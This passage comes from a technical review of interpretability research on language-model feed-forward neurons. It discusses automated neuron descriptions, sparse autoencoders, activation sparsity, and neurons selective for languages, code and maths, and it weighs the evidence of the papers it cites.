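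Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for single units, against 14% of the random sets. On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers attribute this partly to the datasets occupying different regions of BERT's vector space, and partly to neighbouring sentences in that space resembling each other, so that the far end of almost any direction will contain a cluster of similar sentences. Random directions produced patterns about as often as single units, in 82% of sets.

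That last result is weaker evidence against reading feed-forward neurons than it seems, because the study examined entries of the final-layer vector that BERT computes for a whole sentence, not feed-forward neurons. As with any entry of the stream vector, there was little reason to expect these to be more meaningful than random directions. The warning about datasets does apply to feed-forward neurons.

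Pooling the datasets would not fully solve the problem either. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ten highest activations from one were all higher than the highest from the other. In those cases, a pooled list of top examples would show only the stronger pattern.

Some meanings did hold up. For 1.9% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. Within a single dataset the figure was 23% to 30%, so most of the apparent relationships were specific to one kind of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote a particular next token should be more consistent. In that paper, the top examples for each such neuron came from at least two kinds of source, which is encouraging but not a very demanding test.

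### Automated descriptions of neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the slow work of reading examples by hand. GPT-4 read text that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 feed-forward neurons, and wrote a short description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

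Most of the descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives their average score as 0.151. OpenAI, which published the descriptions, reported that scores were worse for larger models and that even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. A low score could therefore mean that a neuron has no simple description or that the model describing it failed to find one.

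Bills and colleagues had some evidence that the neurons were part of the problem. They started from random directions in layer 10 and adjusted each one to match its description better. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, these directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the procedure optimised the directions for that score, so the result shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but not whether the model uses them.

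Even descriptions with high scores could be inaccurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences that fitted each description and searched for other text that fired the neuron. Only 64% of the strings that fitted a description fired its neuron, and 50% of the strings that fired a neuron fitted its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired in another about Philadelphia.

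The original scoring could easily miss such errors because it used five top excerpts and five random ones for each neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of excerpts, the chance that any of the five random ones contains it is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' test is strict in a different way, because it counts even the weakest activation above zero as firing.

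Probes trained on 16 neurons whose descriptions resembled the target had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for probes trained on 16 random neurons from the same layer. The small difference supports the idea that the model spreads information about a concept across many neurons.

Later descriptions were much better. Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gated model, for about five cents each. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the best. They also described the strongest positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, had positive activations for "east" and negative ones for places in the Pacific Northwest. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61, and a human expert's scored 0.55.

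Part of the improvement comes from the scoring. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions using a model they had trained on similar descriptions to predict activations. With an untrained predictor, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. These are still well above 0.151, but that score came from a different model and different text. The results suggest that the poor scores of 2023 were due as much to the explainer as to the neurons. However, 20 of the 25 excerpts used to choose each description were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, so a neuron could score well and still respond to other things when it fires weakly.

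### How researchers build learned features

If a layer stores its features in superposition, researchers might be able to recover them because only a few are present at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this as a standard mathematical problem, finding a set of directions such that a few of them add up to each observed vector. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately. It takes the vector a of all the neurons' activations on a token, computes a larger number of feature activations fᵢ, and uses them to rebuild the original:

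fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(a − b) + cᵢ)

â = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₘ·dₘ

Training adjusts the reading weights eᵢ, the constants b and cᵢ, and the feature directions dᵢ, which all have length 1, to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the two-neuron example, chess produces the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder could rebuild this vector from the directions for French and code, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with feature activations that sum to 2. With a separate chess direction along (1, 1), it needs only one feature activation of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours giving chess its own feature, although no neuron is dedicated to it.

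A transcoder has the same wide hidden layer and kind of penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the stream vector x that enters the feed-forward layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, FFN(x). It can therefore replace the whole layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes activations that the layer's neurons have already computed.

### Neurons and features compared

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 feed-forward neurons, and most closely studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features. One of the researchers scored a total of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw text from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, not only the top examples, and scored how well each level fitted a single explanation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that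 the rater could not form a hypothesis, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

The gap between features and neurons was smaller in an automated test. The test gave a language model a description of when a unit was active and had it identify which tokens the unit promotes. The model's answers were correct 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

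One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron corresponds to the feature, so someone reading the neurons one at a time would have missed it. Its direction has noticeable weight on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

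This is good evidence that features were the better unit in this model. How far the result extends is less clear, because a model with only 512 neurons is under unusually strong pressure to use each one for several purposes. Comparisons from 2026 cover larger models. The autoencoder also had eight times as many features as neurons, so each feature could be narrower, and the analysis left out 460 features that never or almost never fired.

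To test whether the features reflect only patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder. It found many features for single tokens, but the others made little sense. At least some of the structure in the original features therefore comes from what the model learned.

### What is wrong with the features

Learned features do not reproduce the layer exactly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer normally provides. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, 256 for every neuron, it kept 94.5%. The missing part could be the hardest to interpret, and a clear description of the features does not cover it.

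Researchers also choose the number of features. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 there were more still. In one large autoencoder, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that smaller autoencoders summarise a fixed set of true features, but features might equally keep splitting for as long as researchers add more. There is therefore no clear answer to how many things the layer detects.

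It also makes the features expensive to describe. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its own method and about $200,000 with earlier ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts hundreds of millions or even billions of features for the largest Llama 3.1 models.

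Features also vary between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, with its own autoencoder, and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. So features recur more reliably than neurons, but many have no close counterpart. Both the language model and the autoencoder changed in this comparison. Training two autoencoders on the same model would show how much of the variation comes from the autoencoder method.

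### Clean neurons and weak firing

This view allows for some clean neurons, which respond to a single feature. In the toy networks, the most important features tended to have their own neurons. Knowing that a text is in French helps a great deal in predicting the next token, which may be why the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are so clean. But clean neurons may be a small minority. The universal neurons, which were mostly easy to interpret, made up only 1% to 5% of the total.

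Many of the toy neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so the examples that activated them most strongly all showed the main feature, while those that activated them less strongly showed a mix of features. Bricken and colleagues report that many real neurons also seem to have one function until one reads the text that activates them moderately.

Weak activations can affect what the model does. Each adds less to the stream than a strong one, but they are far more common. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they were trying to explain depended on activations below the range their descriptions covered. They also found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text with no connection to the Bible. Learned features have a milder version of this problem. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared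 with 98% when it is strongly active.

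## Whether sparse firing shows that neurons have functions

In a trained ReLU model, a typical token activates only a few percent of a layer's neurons. This could be because each active neuron has a function related to the token. But if training makes neurons inactive for reasons unrelated to the text, sparse firing is weak evidence that the rest specialise.

### Sparsity before and after training

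*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers trained T5-Base, a ReLU model with 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each, on web text. During training, the share of non-zero activations fell from about half to an average of 2.7%, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest.

A low average could just mean that the same few neurons fire all the time. To check, the researchers ran 409,600 tokens through a trained T5-Base and counted how often each neuron in the first layer fired. A few fired on around half of the tokens, but 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four. So which neurons fire depends on the input in this model. In OPT, by contrast, many early neurons never fire.

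Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had under 1% non-zero activations, while no layer in the shallower models had so few. Making the layers wider also lowered the percentage. The number of neurons that fired for each token rose, but by a smaller proportion than the width.

### Networks trained on noise

A neuron that specialised in one part of the structure in text or images would be silent most of the time. If specialisation were the whole explanation for sparse firing, a network trained on data without structure should fire densely. The researchers tested this on vision transformers, which classify images but have the same kind of feed-forward layers, and used ReLU in place of the usual smooth activation function. In a model trained on 14 million ordinary images, an average of 6.3% of activations were non-zero. They then removed different kinds of structure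 from the training data.

| Training data | Non-zero activations after training |
|---|---|
| Real images with random labels | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels in place of each image | Under 10% in every layer |
| Endless random pixels with random labels, no image seen twice | About 10% to 20% in the middle layers; the first four layers sparser than with real images |

In the first two experiments, the network can still learn by memorising which label goes with which image. A neuron that fires for a few memorised images has a function, though not one that people would recognise. These results therefore show that sparsity doesn't require natural kinds of input, but they don't show that it can arise without any specialisation.

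In the third and strongest experiment, images and labels were unrelated and nothing repeated, so the network couldn't do better than guessing. Its middle layers were denser than those of a normal model, which suggests that structure in the data contributes to sparsity. But their density still fell far below the initial 50%, even though there were no kinds of input to specialise in.

All three experiments used vision models, so they apply to language models only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since the layers are similar and both kinds of model become sparse in ordinary training. However, the same tokens recur even in random text, and a language model's early layers might behave differently. Training a language model on random tokens would be a more direct test.

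### Why training would turn neurons off

The researchers suggest that sparsity comes from the training process itself, and support this with an argument about gradients (the rates at which the loss changes as each quantity in the network changes). Take a network whose output is the sum of its last layer's neurons, each contributing its activation aᵢ times its output vector vᵢ. With a target y and squared error, the loss is

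loss = ½·‖a₁·v₁ + … + aₙ·vₙ − y‖²

and its gradient with respect to one neuron's activation is

∂loss/∂aᵢ = aᵢ·‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ·(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y

Before training, the output vectors are random and unrelated to each other and to the target, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is positive whenever the neuron fires, so lowering the activation lowers the loss on average.

For example, suppose a network has a single neuron, whose output weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its activation is 2 and the target is 3. The loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5 in one case and ½(−2 − 3)² = 12.5 in the other, which averages 6.5. Reducing the activation to 1 lowers the average to 5, and silencing the neuron lowers it to 4.5. The average falls because an untrained neuron adds only noise to the output. The researchers prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models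 use.

The argument is sound but limited. It covers only the last feed-forward layer, and only the start of training, because after the first update the output vectors are no longer independent of the targets. It explains why activations begin to fall, but not why they settle at 3% instead of 30%. It is also compatible with specialisation. Once a neuron's output helps with some inputs, training no longer pushes against its firing on those inputs in the same way, so the general pressure against firing could be what restricts the neuron to those inputs.

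Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, point out that this and three other explanations all rely on shallow networks, a single training step or unusual training methods. Their own explanation applies to deep networks throughout training. A ReLU neuron that doesn't fire has a gradient of zero for its input weights, so only firing neurons contribute to the layer's total. Counting each token separately, this gives

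neurons firing = total squared gradient / average squared gradient per firing neuron

They show that the numerator measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Standard training tends to find flat regions of the loss, which would keep the numerator small.

The equation holds for any ReLU network, sparse or not, so the explanation depends on how the numerator and denominator change. When Peng and colleagues measured them in a vision transformer, both rose during training. Because the numerator rose, the loss did not become flatter by their measure. The number of firing neurons fell because the denominator, the average squared gradient per firing neuron, rose faster. The theory doesn't fully explain that rise.

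In a second, more revealing experiment, Peng and colleagues designed activation functions with a flat stretch like ReLU's, but with a clearly non-zero output there instead of zero. In most layers, at least 70% of activations still fell on the flat stretch. Training seems to favour neurons that don't react to small changes in their input, and in a ReLU model such neurons happen to output zero. The researchers had modified the network to strengthen the effect, so it may be weaker in ordinary training.

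Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer on web text and counted the neurons that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the first layer, 13.3% of neurons fired with their standard learning rate (the size of the training steps), and 37.4% fired with a learning rate one-third as large. The data were the same, so the difference must come from how the model was learning.

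They also trained a second model with each layer cut down to the number of neurons that the first model had used. If the unused neurons had been surplus, the smaller model should have used nearly all its neurons. Instead, its first layer used only 18% of its 7,455 neurons, compared with 23% in the larger model, and the smaller model performed substantially worse. This is good evidence that the share of unused neurons doesn't measure how many functions a layer needs.

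### How the activation function changes the count

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained three gated models that differed only in how they handled activations. One used the smooth Swish function in its gates, one used ReLU, and one used ReLU with an added penalty on the total size of the activations. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, and was trained on 30 billion tokens.

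| Gate | Non-zero neurons per layer | Share | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 5,632 | 100% | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 | 16% | 46.4% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 29 | 0.5% | 46.2% |

These models are almost equally capable, yet one fires all its neurons on a typical token and another fires one in 200. They may divide their work among neurons very differently, but the counts alone can't show this, because Swish activations are almost never exactly zero and so almost always count as firing.

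Exact zeros are common in other models of the ReLU family. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU, which replaces max(0, z) with its square. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero. In Modded-NanoGPT, a small model, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training, although nothing in the training objective rewarded sparsity. Nemotron's figure varied little across 256 batches, with a lowest batch average of 91.8%, but averaging over a whole batch could hide large differences between kinds of input, such as French and code.

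For models with smooth gates, a more useful measure is Szatkowski and colleagues' critical sparsity, the sparsity at which a model retains 99% of its performance. It was 50% for Gemma3-1B, 52% for Llama 3.1-8B and 74% for Gemma3-27B. Instruction tuning raised it to 84% in Gemma3-27B but made no difference in Gemma3-1B.

As sparsity rises further, the damage grows quickly. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) zeroed the smallest entries in the inputs to a model's weight matrices, which include the feed-forward activations. The perplexity of Llama3-8B rose from 6.75 to 8.34 with half of the entries zeroed, and to 11.62 with 60% zeroed. They also found that the share of neurons active on every token falls exponentially as the text gets longer, which they take as a sign that different inputs use sets of neurons that overlap only weakly. But chance alone would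 produce the same curve, because if every token used a random half of the neurons, the share active on all of n tokens would be 0.5ⁿ.

To repair the damage, they gave the reduced model a set of constant activations, the same for every input, and trained only those. With half of the entries zeroed, constants trained on a different collection of text lowered perplexity from 8.34 to 7.95, undoing about a quarter of the damage. Some of what the weak activations contribute therefore doesn't depend on the input, much as Dam and Gopalakrishnan found for closed gates.

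### Which tokens fire the most neurons

Cetin and colleagues found that the number of neurons that fire varies with the text, which might not be the case if firing were only a by-product of training. They ran about a million tokens through their penalised ReLU model and ranked the common tokens by how many neurons each one fired on average. The lowest included parts of web links, such as "doi", "nih" and "gov", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The highest included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring". The first few tokens of a text also fired far more neurons than later ones.

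Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates its computation on informative tokens and on positions where earlier text offers little help. This is plausible, particularly for a model trained with a penalty on activations, because the penalty should limit firing mainly to where it improves predictions. After "doesn", for example, the next token is nearly certain, so activating more neurons would improve the prediction very little.

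The evidence is thin, though. It consists of a dozen tokens from the two ends of a ranking, and the two groups differ in several ways. "Vermont" is more informative than "doesn", but the token after it is also harder to predict, and either difference could explain the ranking. The penalised model is unusual too, since over 30% of its neurons are dead.

More importantly, the result is about how many neurons fire, not which ones. "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" could activate equally large sets with no neurons in common, or almost identical sets of general-purpose neurons that handle anything difficult. Only separate sets would suggest that neurons specialise by kind of input. Comparing the neurons that fire for place names with those that fire for chemicals would help settle this.

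### Tasks that need the weaker neurons

The tasks a model can still do with fewer neurons offer another link between sparsity and content. In *Sirius*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) switched off half of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gated model, and compared its results on different tasks. They used two methods to choose which neurons to keep. GRIFFIN keeps the same neurons for the whole answer, while the other method chooses again for each token according to the size of the gate's output.

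| Task | All neurons | Half, one set per prompt | Half, a new set per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (word overlap) | 12.4 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Conversational questions about a passage | 61.5% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| School maths problems | 75.5% | 38.6% | 58.7% |
| Python programming | 56.0% | 20.7% | 45.7% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 62.3% | 55.6% | 53.0% |

The model did well when the answer was in the prompt and badly when it had to reason or recall knowledge. On the questions about a passage, it did slightly better with half of its neurons than with all of them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues conclude that contextual sparsity preserves a model's understanding of the prompt but not its reasoning. The maths and programming results suggest that the neurons a model needs change during an answer, since choosing them again for every token helped a great deal.

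The missing neurons were not necessarily specialised for reasoning, because the same small loss of accuracy could affect some tasks much more than others. A summary with a few odd words still scores well, but one wrong step usually ruins a maths solution. If a problem takes five steps and the reduced model gets each step right 87% as often as the full model, its score will halve (0.87⁵ is about 0.50), which is roughly what happened with one set of neurons per prompt.

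A further experiment supports this explanation. Zhou, Chen and colleagues used the full model to check each token of the reduced model's maths solutions and replace those it gave a very low probability. Replacing 6% of the tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, and replacing 11% recovered all of it. The reduced model usually followed the same line of reasoning as the full one but made isolated mistakes, often in arithmetic.

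So the weaker half of the neurons makes little difference on most tokens but is essential on a few. Those few could be tokens that call for specialised neurons, such as ones for arithmetic, or tokens where the model is nearly undecided and any disturbance changes its choice. To find out which, one would have to restore different groups of neurons where the reduced model goes wrong and see whether the same group helps each time.

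### What a firing rate can and cannot establish

Sparse firing lets a model skip much of its arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the inputs that fire a neuron have anything in common. Suppose a neuron's activations on a million tokens were shuffled, so that each activation belonged to a random token. The neuron would fire just as often, and the layer's average sparsity would not change, but any connection with French or code would be gone. Any measure based only on how often neurons fire would therefore give the same result for the real and shuffled activations.

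Layers with similar sparsity can also work quite differently. The table compares the first and last layers of Wild and Anderson's six-layer model.

| | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire on an average token | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Neurons that fire at least once in 512 tokens | 12.2% | 58.0% |
| Neurons that fire at least once in 8,192 tokens | 13.3% | 95.6% |
| Share of a 512-token text on which the median active neuron fires | 13.5% | 0.6% |

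In the first layer, a small set of neurons fires repeatedly, while in the last layer nearly all the neurons fire, each rarely. Only the last layer looks like a collection of detectors for particular things. Even there, the pattern doesn't prove that the neurons are detectors, because a neuron that fired at random on one token in 500 would also fire at least once in about 64% of 512-token texts and in practically every batch.

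A firing rate can still rule out some functions. If a kind of input makes up a share q of all tokens and a neuron fires on a share f, at most q/f of its firings can be on that kind. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, so if a neuron fired on 3% of those tokens, at least 95% of its firings would be on something else. In the first layer of T5-Base, 99% of neurons fire on more than 1% of tokens, which is too often for any of them to respond only to a rare word, though they might still fire most strongly for one. For more common text, such as English prose or program code, the limit is too loose to rule out much.

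## Which kinds of context have neurons of their own

A firing rate doesn't show which kinds of text activate a neuron, so researchers looking for specialised neurons have to compare activations between kinds of text. Two studies from mid-2026 that made this comparison seem to disagree. In one, hardly any neurons responded more to one academic subject than to another. In the other, neurons that recur across models responded more to code and maths as model size increased. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measured specialisation.

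### A neuron's share of activity

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, studied three gated models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. They made two comparisons, each of four kinds of text. The first covered English encyclopaedia articles, short Python programs, Spanish and Chinese. The second covered English-language exam questions on quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

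For each neuron, they averaged the absolute activation over all the tokens of one kind of text, which gives Mₖ for kind k. The neuron's share for that kind is

shareₖ = Mₖ / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each kind of text. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons with a share above 60%. This is a demanding standard, because a neuron has to be more than four and a half times as active in one kind of text as it is, on average, in the other three. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a share of exactly 60%.

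No neuron in any of the models had a share above 60% for an academic subject. At least 99% of neurons had a share below 39% for every subject, so even in the subject where they were most active, they were less than twice as active as in the others. Yet a linear probe could identify the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy, presumably by combining small differences in activity across many neurons.

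For languages and code, 1.14% of neurons in Qwen, 0.65% in Llama and 0.84% in Mistral had shares above 60%, or about 8,200 neurons altogether. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the lack of subject neurons, because noise would tend to push some shares up.

### What each group of neurons damages

To test whether the models use these neurons, Armstrong and colleagues took the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each kind of text and set their activations to zero. (They left out the most active 0.1% of neurons, because removing those harms everything.) They then measured the loss on all four kinds of text and subtracted the loss with an equal number of random neurons off:

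damage of A's neurons to B = loss on B with A's neurons off − loss on B with random neurons off

The results form a four-by-four table called a damage matrix. The diagonal entries show how much each group of neurons matters for its own kind of text, and the off-diagonal entries show how much it matters for the other kinds. The averages below are in nats, the units of a loss based on natural logarithms.

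| Model | Damage to the neurons' own kind of text | Damage to the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

A rise in loss of 1.82 nats multiplies perplexity by about 6, and a rise of 3.37 nats by about 29. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral, where switching off the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, and raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. These double dissociations, in models trained on real text, are strong evidence that languages and code have neurons of their own.

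However, the damage doesn't come only from the neurons that passed 60%. The four groups together contain about 8% of a model's neurons, and at most 1.14% passed the threshold, so at least 86% of the neurons switched off had fallen short of it. A group of 2% causes about 94% of the largest observed damage according to the paper's introduction, but an average of 72% according to its results section. The 72% figure seems safer, since the share was only about 92% even for Chinese in Mistral, where the damage was most concentrated.

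Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the groups for different languages hardly overlap, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.003 at most. This adds little evidence of specialisation, because a neuron's four shares must add up to 100%, so a neuron with a high share for Spanish can't also have a high share for Chinese. The groups for academic subjects barely overlapped either, although none of their neurons had a share above 60%.

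Most of the Chinese and Spanish neurons were in the last layers, while the English and code neurons were spread fairly evenly across layers. Neurons in the last layers can influence little besides the choice of the next token. The damaged model may therefore have done worse on Chinese partly because it could no longer write Chinese characters, even if it still understood them. Asking it questions in Chinese and having it answer in English would help show whether it still understood Chinese.

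### The damage to academic subjects

The neurons for academic subjects show some selectivity, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage matrices for these subjects as flat. They measured damage as lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Switching off a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.121 to 0.181, depending on the model, and on the other subjects by 0.031 to 0.076. If these are fractions of the questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on the subject itself and by 3 to 8 on the others.

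The paper states that the average damage to matching subjects was at most 2.4 times the average damage to other subjects in every model. That can't be right, because the model with an average of 0.031 for the other subjects must have had at least 0.121 for the matching ones, which is 3.9 times as much. Part of the damage was general, since switching off the elementary-science neurons hurt performance on all four subjects, but the damage was still greater on average for the matching subject in all three models.

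These results are also hard to compare with those for languages, because one set of experiments measured loss and the other measured accuracy. Loss can rise without limit, but accuracy on four-option questions can't fall much below 25%, so a model that starts at 60% has only about 35 points to lose. Accuracy also doesn't change when a model becomes less sure of an answer but still picks it. Languages probably do have more specialised neurons than subjects, since the shares differ in the same direction and Armstrong and colleagues calculated those identically for both, but how much more specialised they are is unclear.

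### Code neurons and arithmetic

The same groups of neurons had a surprising effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written in English. The table shows each model's accuracy on 150 of the problems.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
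| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Switching off the code neurons lowered the score by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did. With only 150 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two to four points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence, but the effect of the code neurons is large and appears in all three models. In Llama, switching off the English neurons also lowered the score by 13 points, and switching off the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.

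Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the Chinese neurons matter for maths in models that saw more Chinese maths in training. They had no figures to support this, and the result for Qwen seems to contradict it. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and presumably saw the most Chinese maths, yet removing its Chinese neurons lowered its maths score by only 1.3 points.

Their conclusion about code is more convincing, but "code neurons" may be too narrow a name. A neuron's share for code depends on which other kinds of text are in the comparison, and this comparison had no maths. Suppose a neuron responds to digits and equals signs, and averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on each of the three languages. Its share for code is 0.6/0.9, or 67%. If maths were added as a fifth kind of text, also at 0.6, the share for code would drop to 40%. Some of the neurons that matter for both code and maths may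 respond to symbols common to both.

### Neurons that recur as models grow

In the second study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) first identified neurons that recur in different models and then examined what kind of text activates them. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart, measured by the correlation between their activations, and called the matched neurons Rosetta neurons. Unlike the earlier search for universal neurons in GPT-2, this method sets no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak.

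The number of matches followed a power law:

Rosetta neurons = c·N^α

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant, and α was between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total is only about 40% as large. The trend held from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. Untrained models produced very few matches and no trend, so the trend isn't just a product of the matching method. Image models had similar exponents, except for the DINOv3 family, whose training puts extra constraints on the middle layers.

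In larger models, the Rosetta neurons were also more selective in their output. Dravid and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's output vector lines up with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, then calculated the excess kurtosis of those values. Excess kurtosis is about zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are far from the rest, as when a neuron promotes only a handful of tokens. The average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. This result concerns a neuron's output, which need not match the text that activates it.

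They explain both trends as a result of competition for neurons. In their model, each feature has an importance that falls with its rank r as 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1. The network has a limited budget, proportional to N, for making features stand out cleanly in single neurons. If sᵣ is how cleanly feature r stands out, the network maximises

Σᵣ r^(−β)·log(1 + sᵣ), with Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a messy feature helps more than polishing one that is already clean. At the best allocation, a little extra budget is worth the same for every feature that receives any, so r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ) must be equal for all of them. This gives

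sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. With β = 2 and a budget of 10,000, the cutoff comes at about rank 101. Four times the budget only moves it to 201, because much of the extra goes to features that were already above the cutoff. The tenth feature, for example, goes from a score of about 101 to about 403. So the number of clean neurons grows more slowly than the model, and the existing ones get cleaner.

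The theory can match any exponent below 1 with a suitable β, so the power law alone is a weak test of it. The growing gap in selectivity between Rosetta neurons and other neurons is better evidence for the theory, though other theories might predict the same gap.

### The shift towards code and maths

If larger models give clean neurons to less important features, more of their Rosetta neurons should respond to specialised text. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron and sorted them by source. The passages came from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. For each kind of source they calculated

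over-representation = share of top passages / share of all tokens

where 1 means no preference. In Pythia, the values for code and maths rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift, and random samples of other neurons did not. All the Pythia models had seen the same training text, so the larger ones had not simply seen more code.

The "maths" category contains only one source, a set of computer-generated exercises that makes up 3.2% of the tokens. Research papers on mathematics are in a broader category for scientific and formal text. A neuron that responded to the rigid format of the exercises would therefore count as a maths neuron. The method also uses only 20 passages per neuron, so it has the same weakness as other work on top-activating text.

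Dravid and colleagues tested one Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B much more thoroughly. They used it to find the JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript made up about 6% of the tokens. They scored each function by the neuron's average activation over its tokens, and selected the highest-scoring functions until they had as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on the selection and measured its perplexity on other JavaScript code.

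| How they selected the code | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| By a JavaScript neuron with no counterpart in the other model | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| By a JavaScript Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| By the true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

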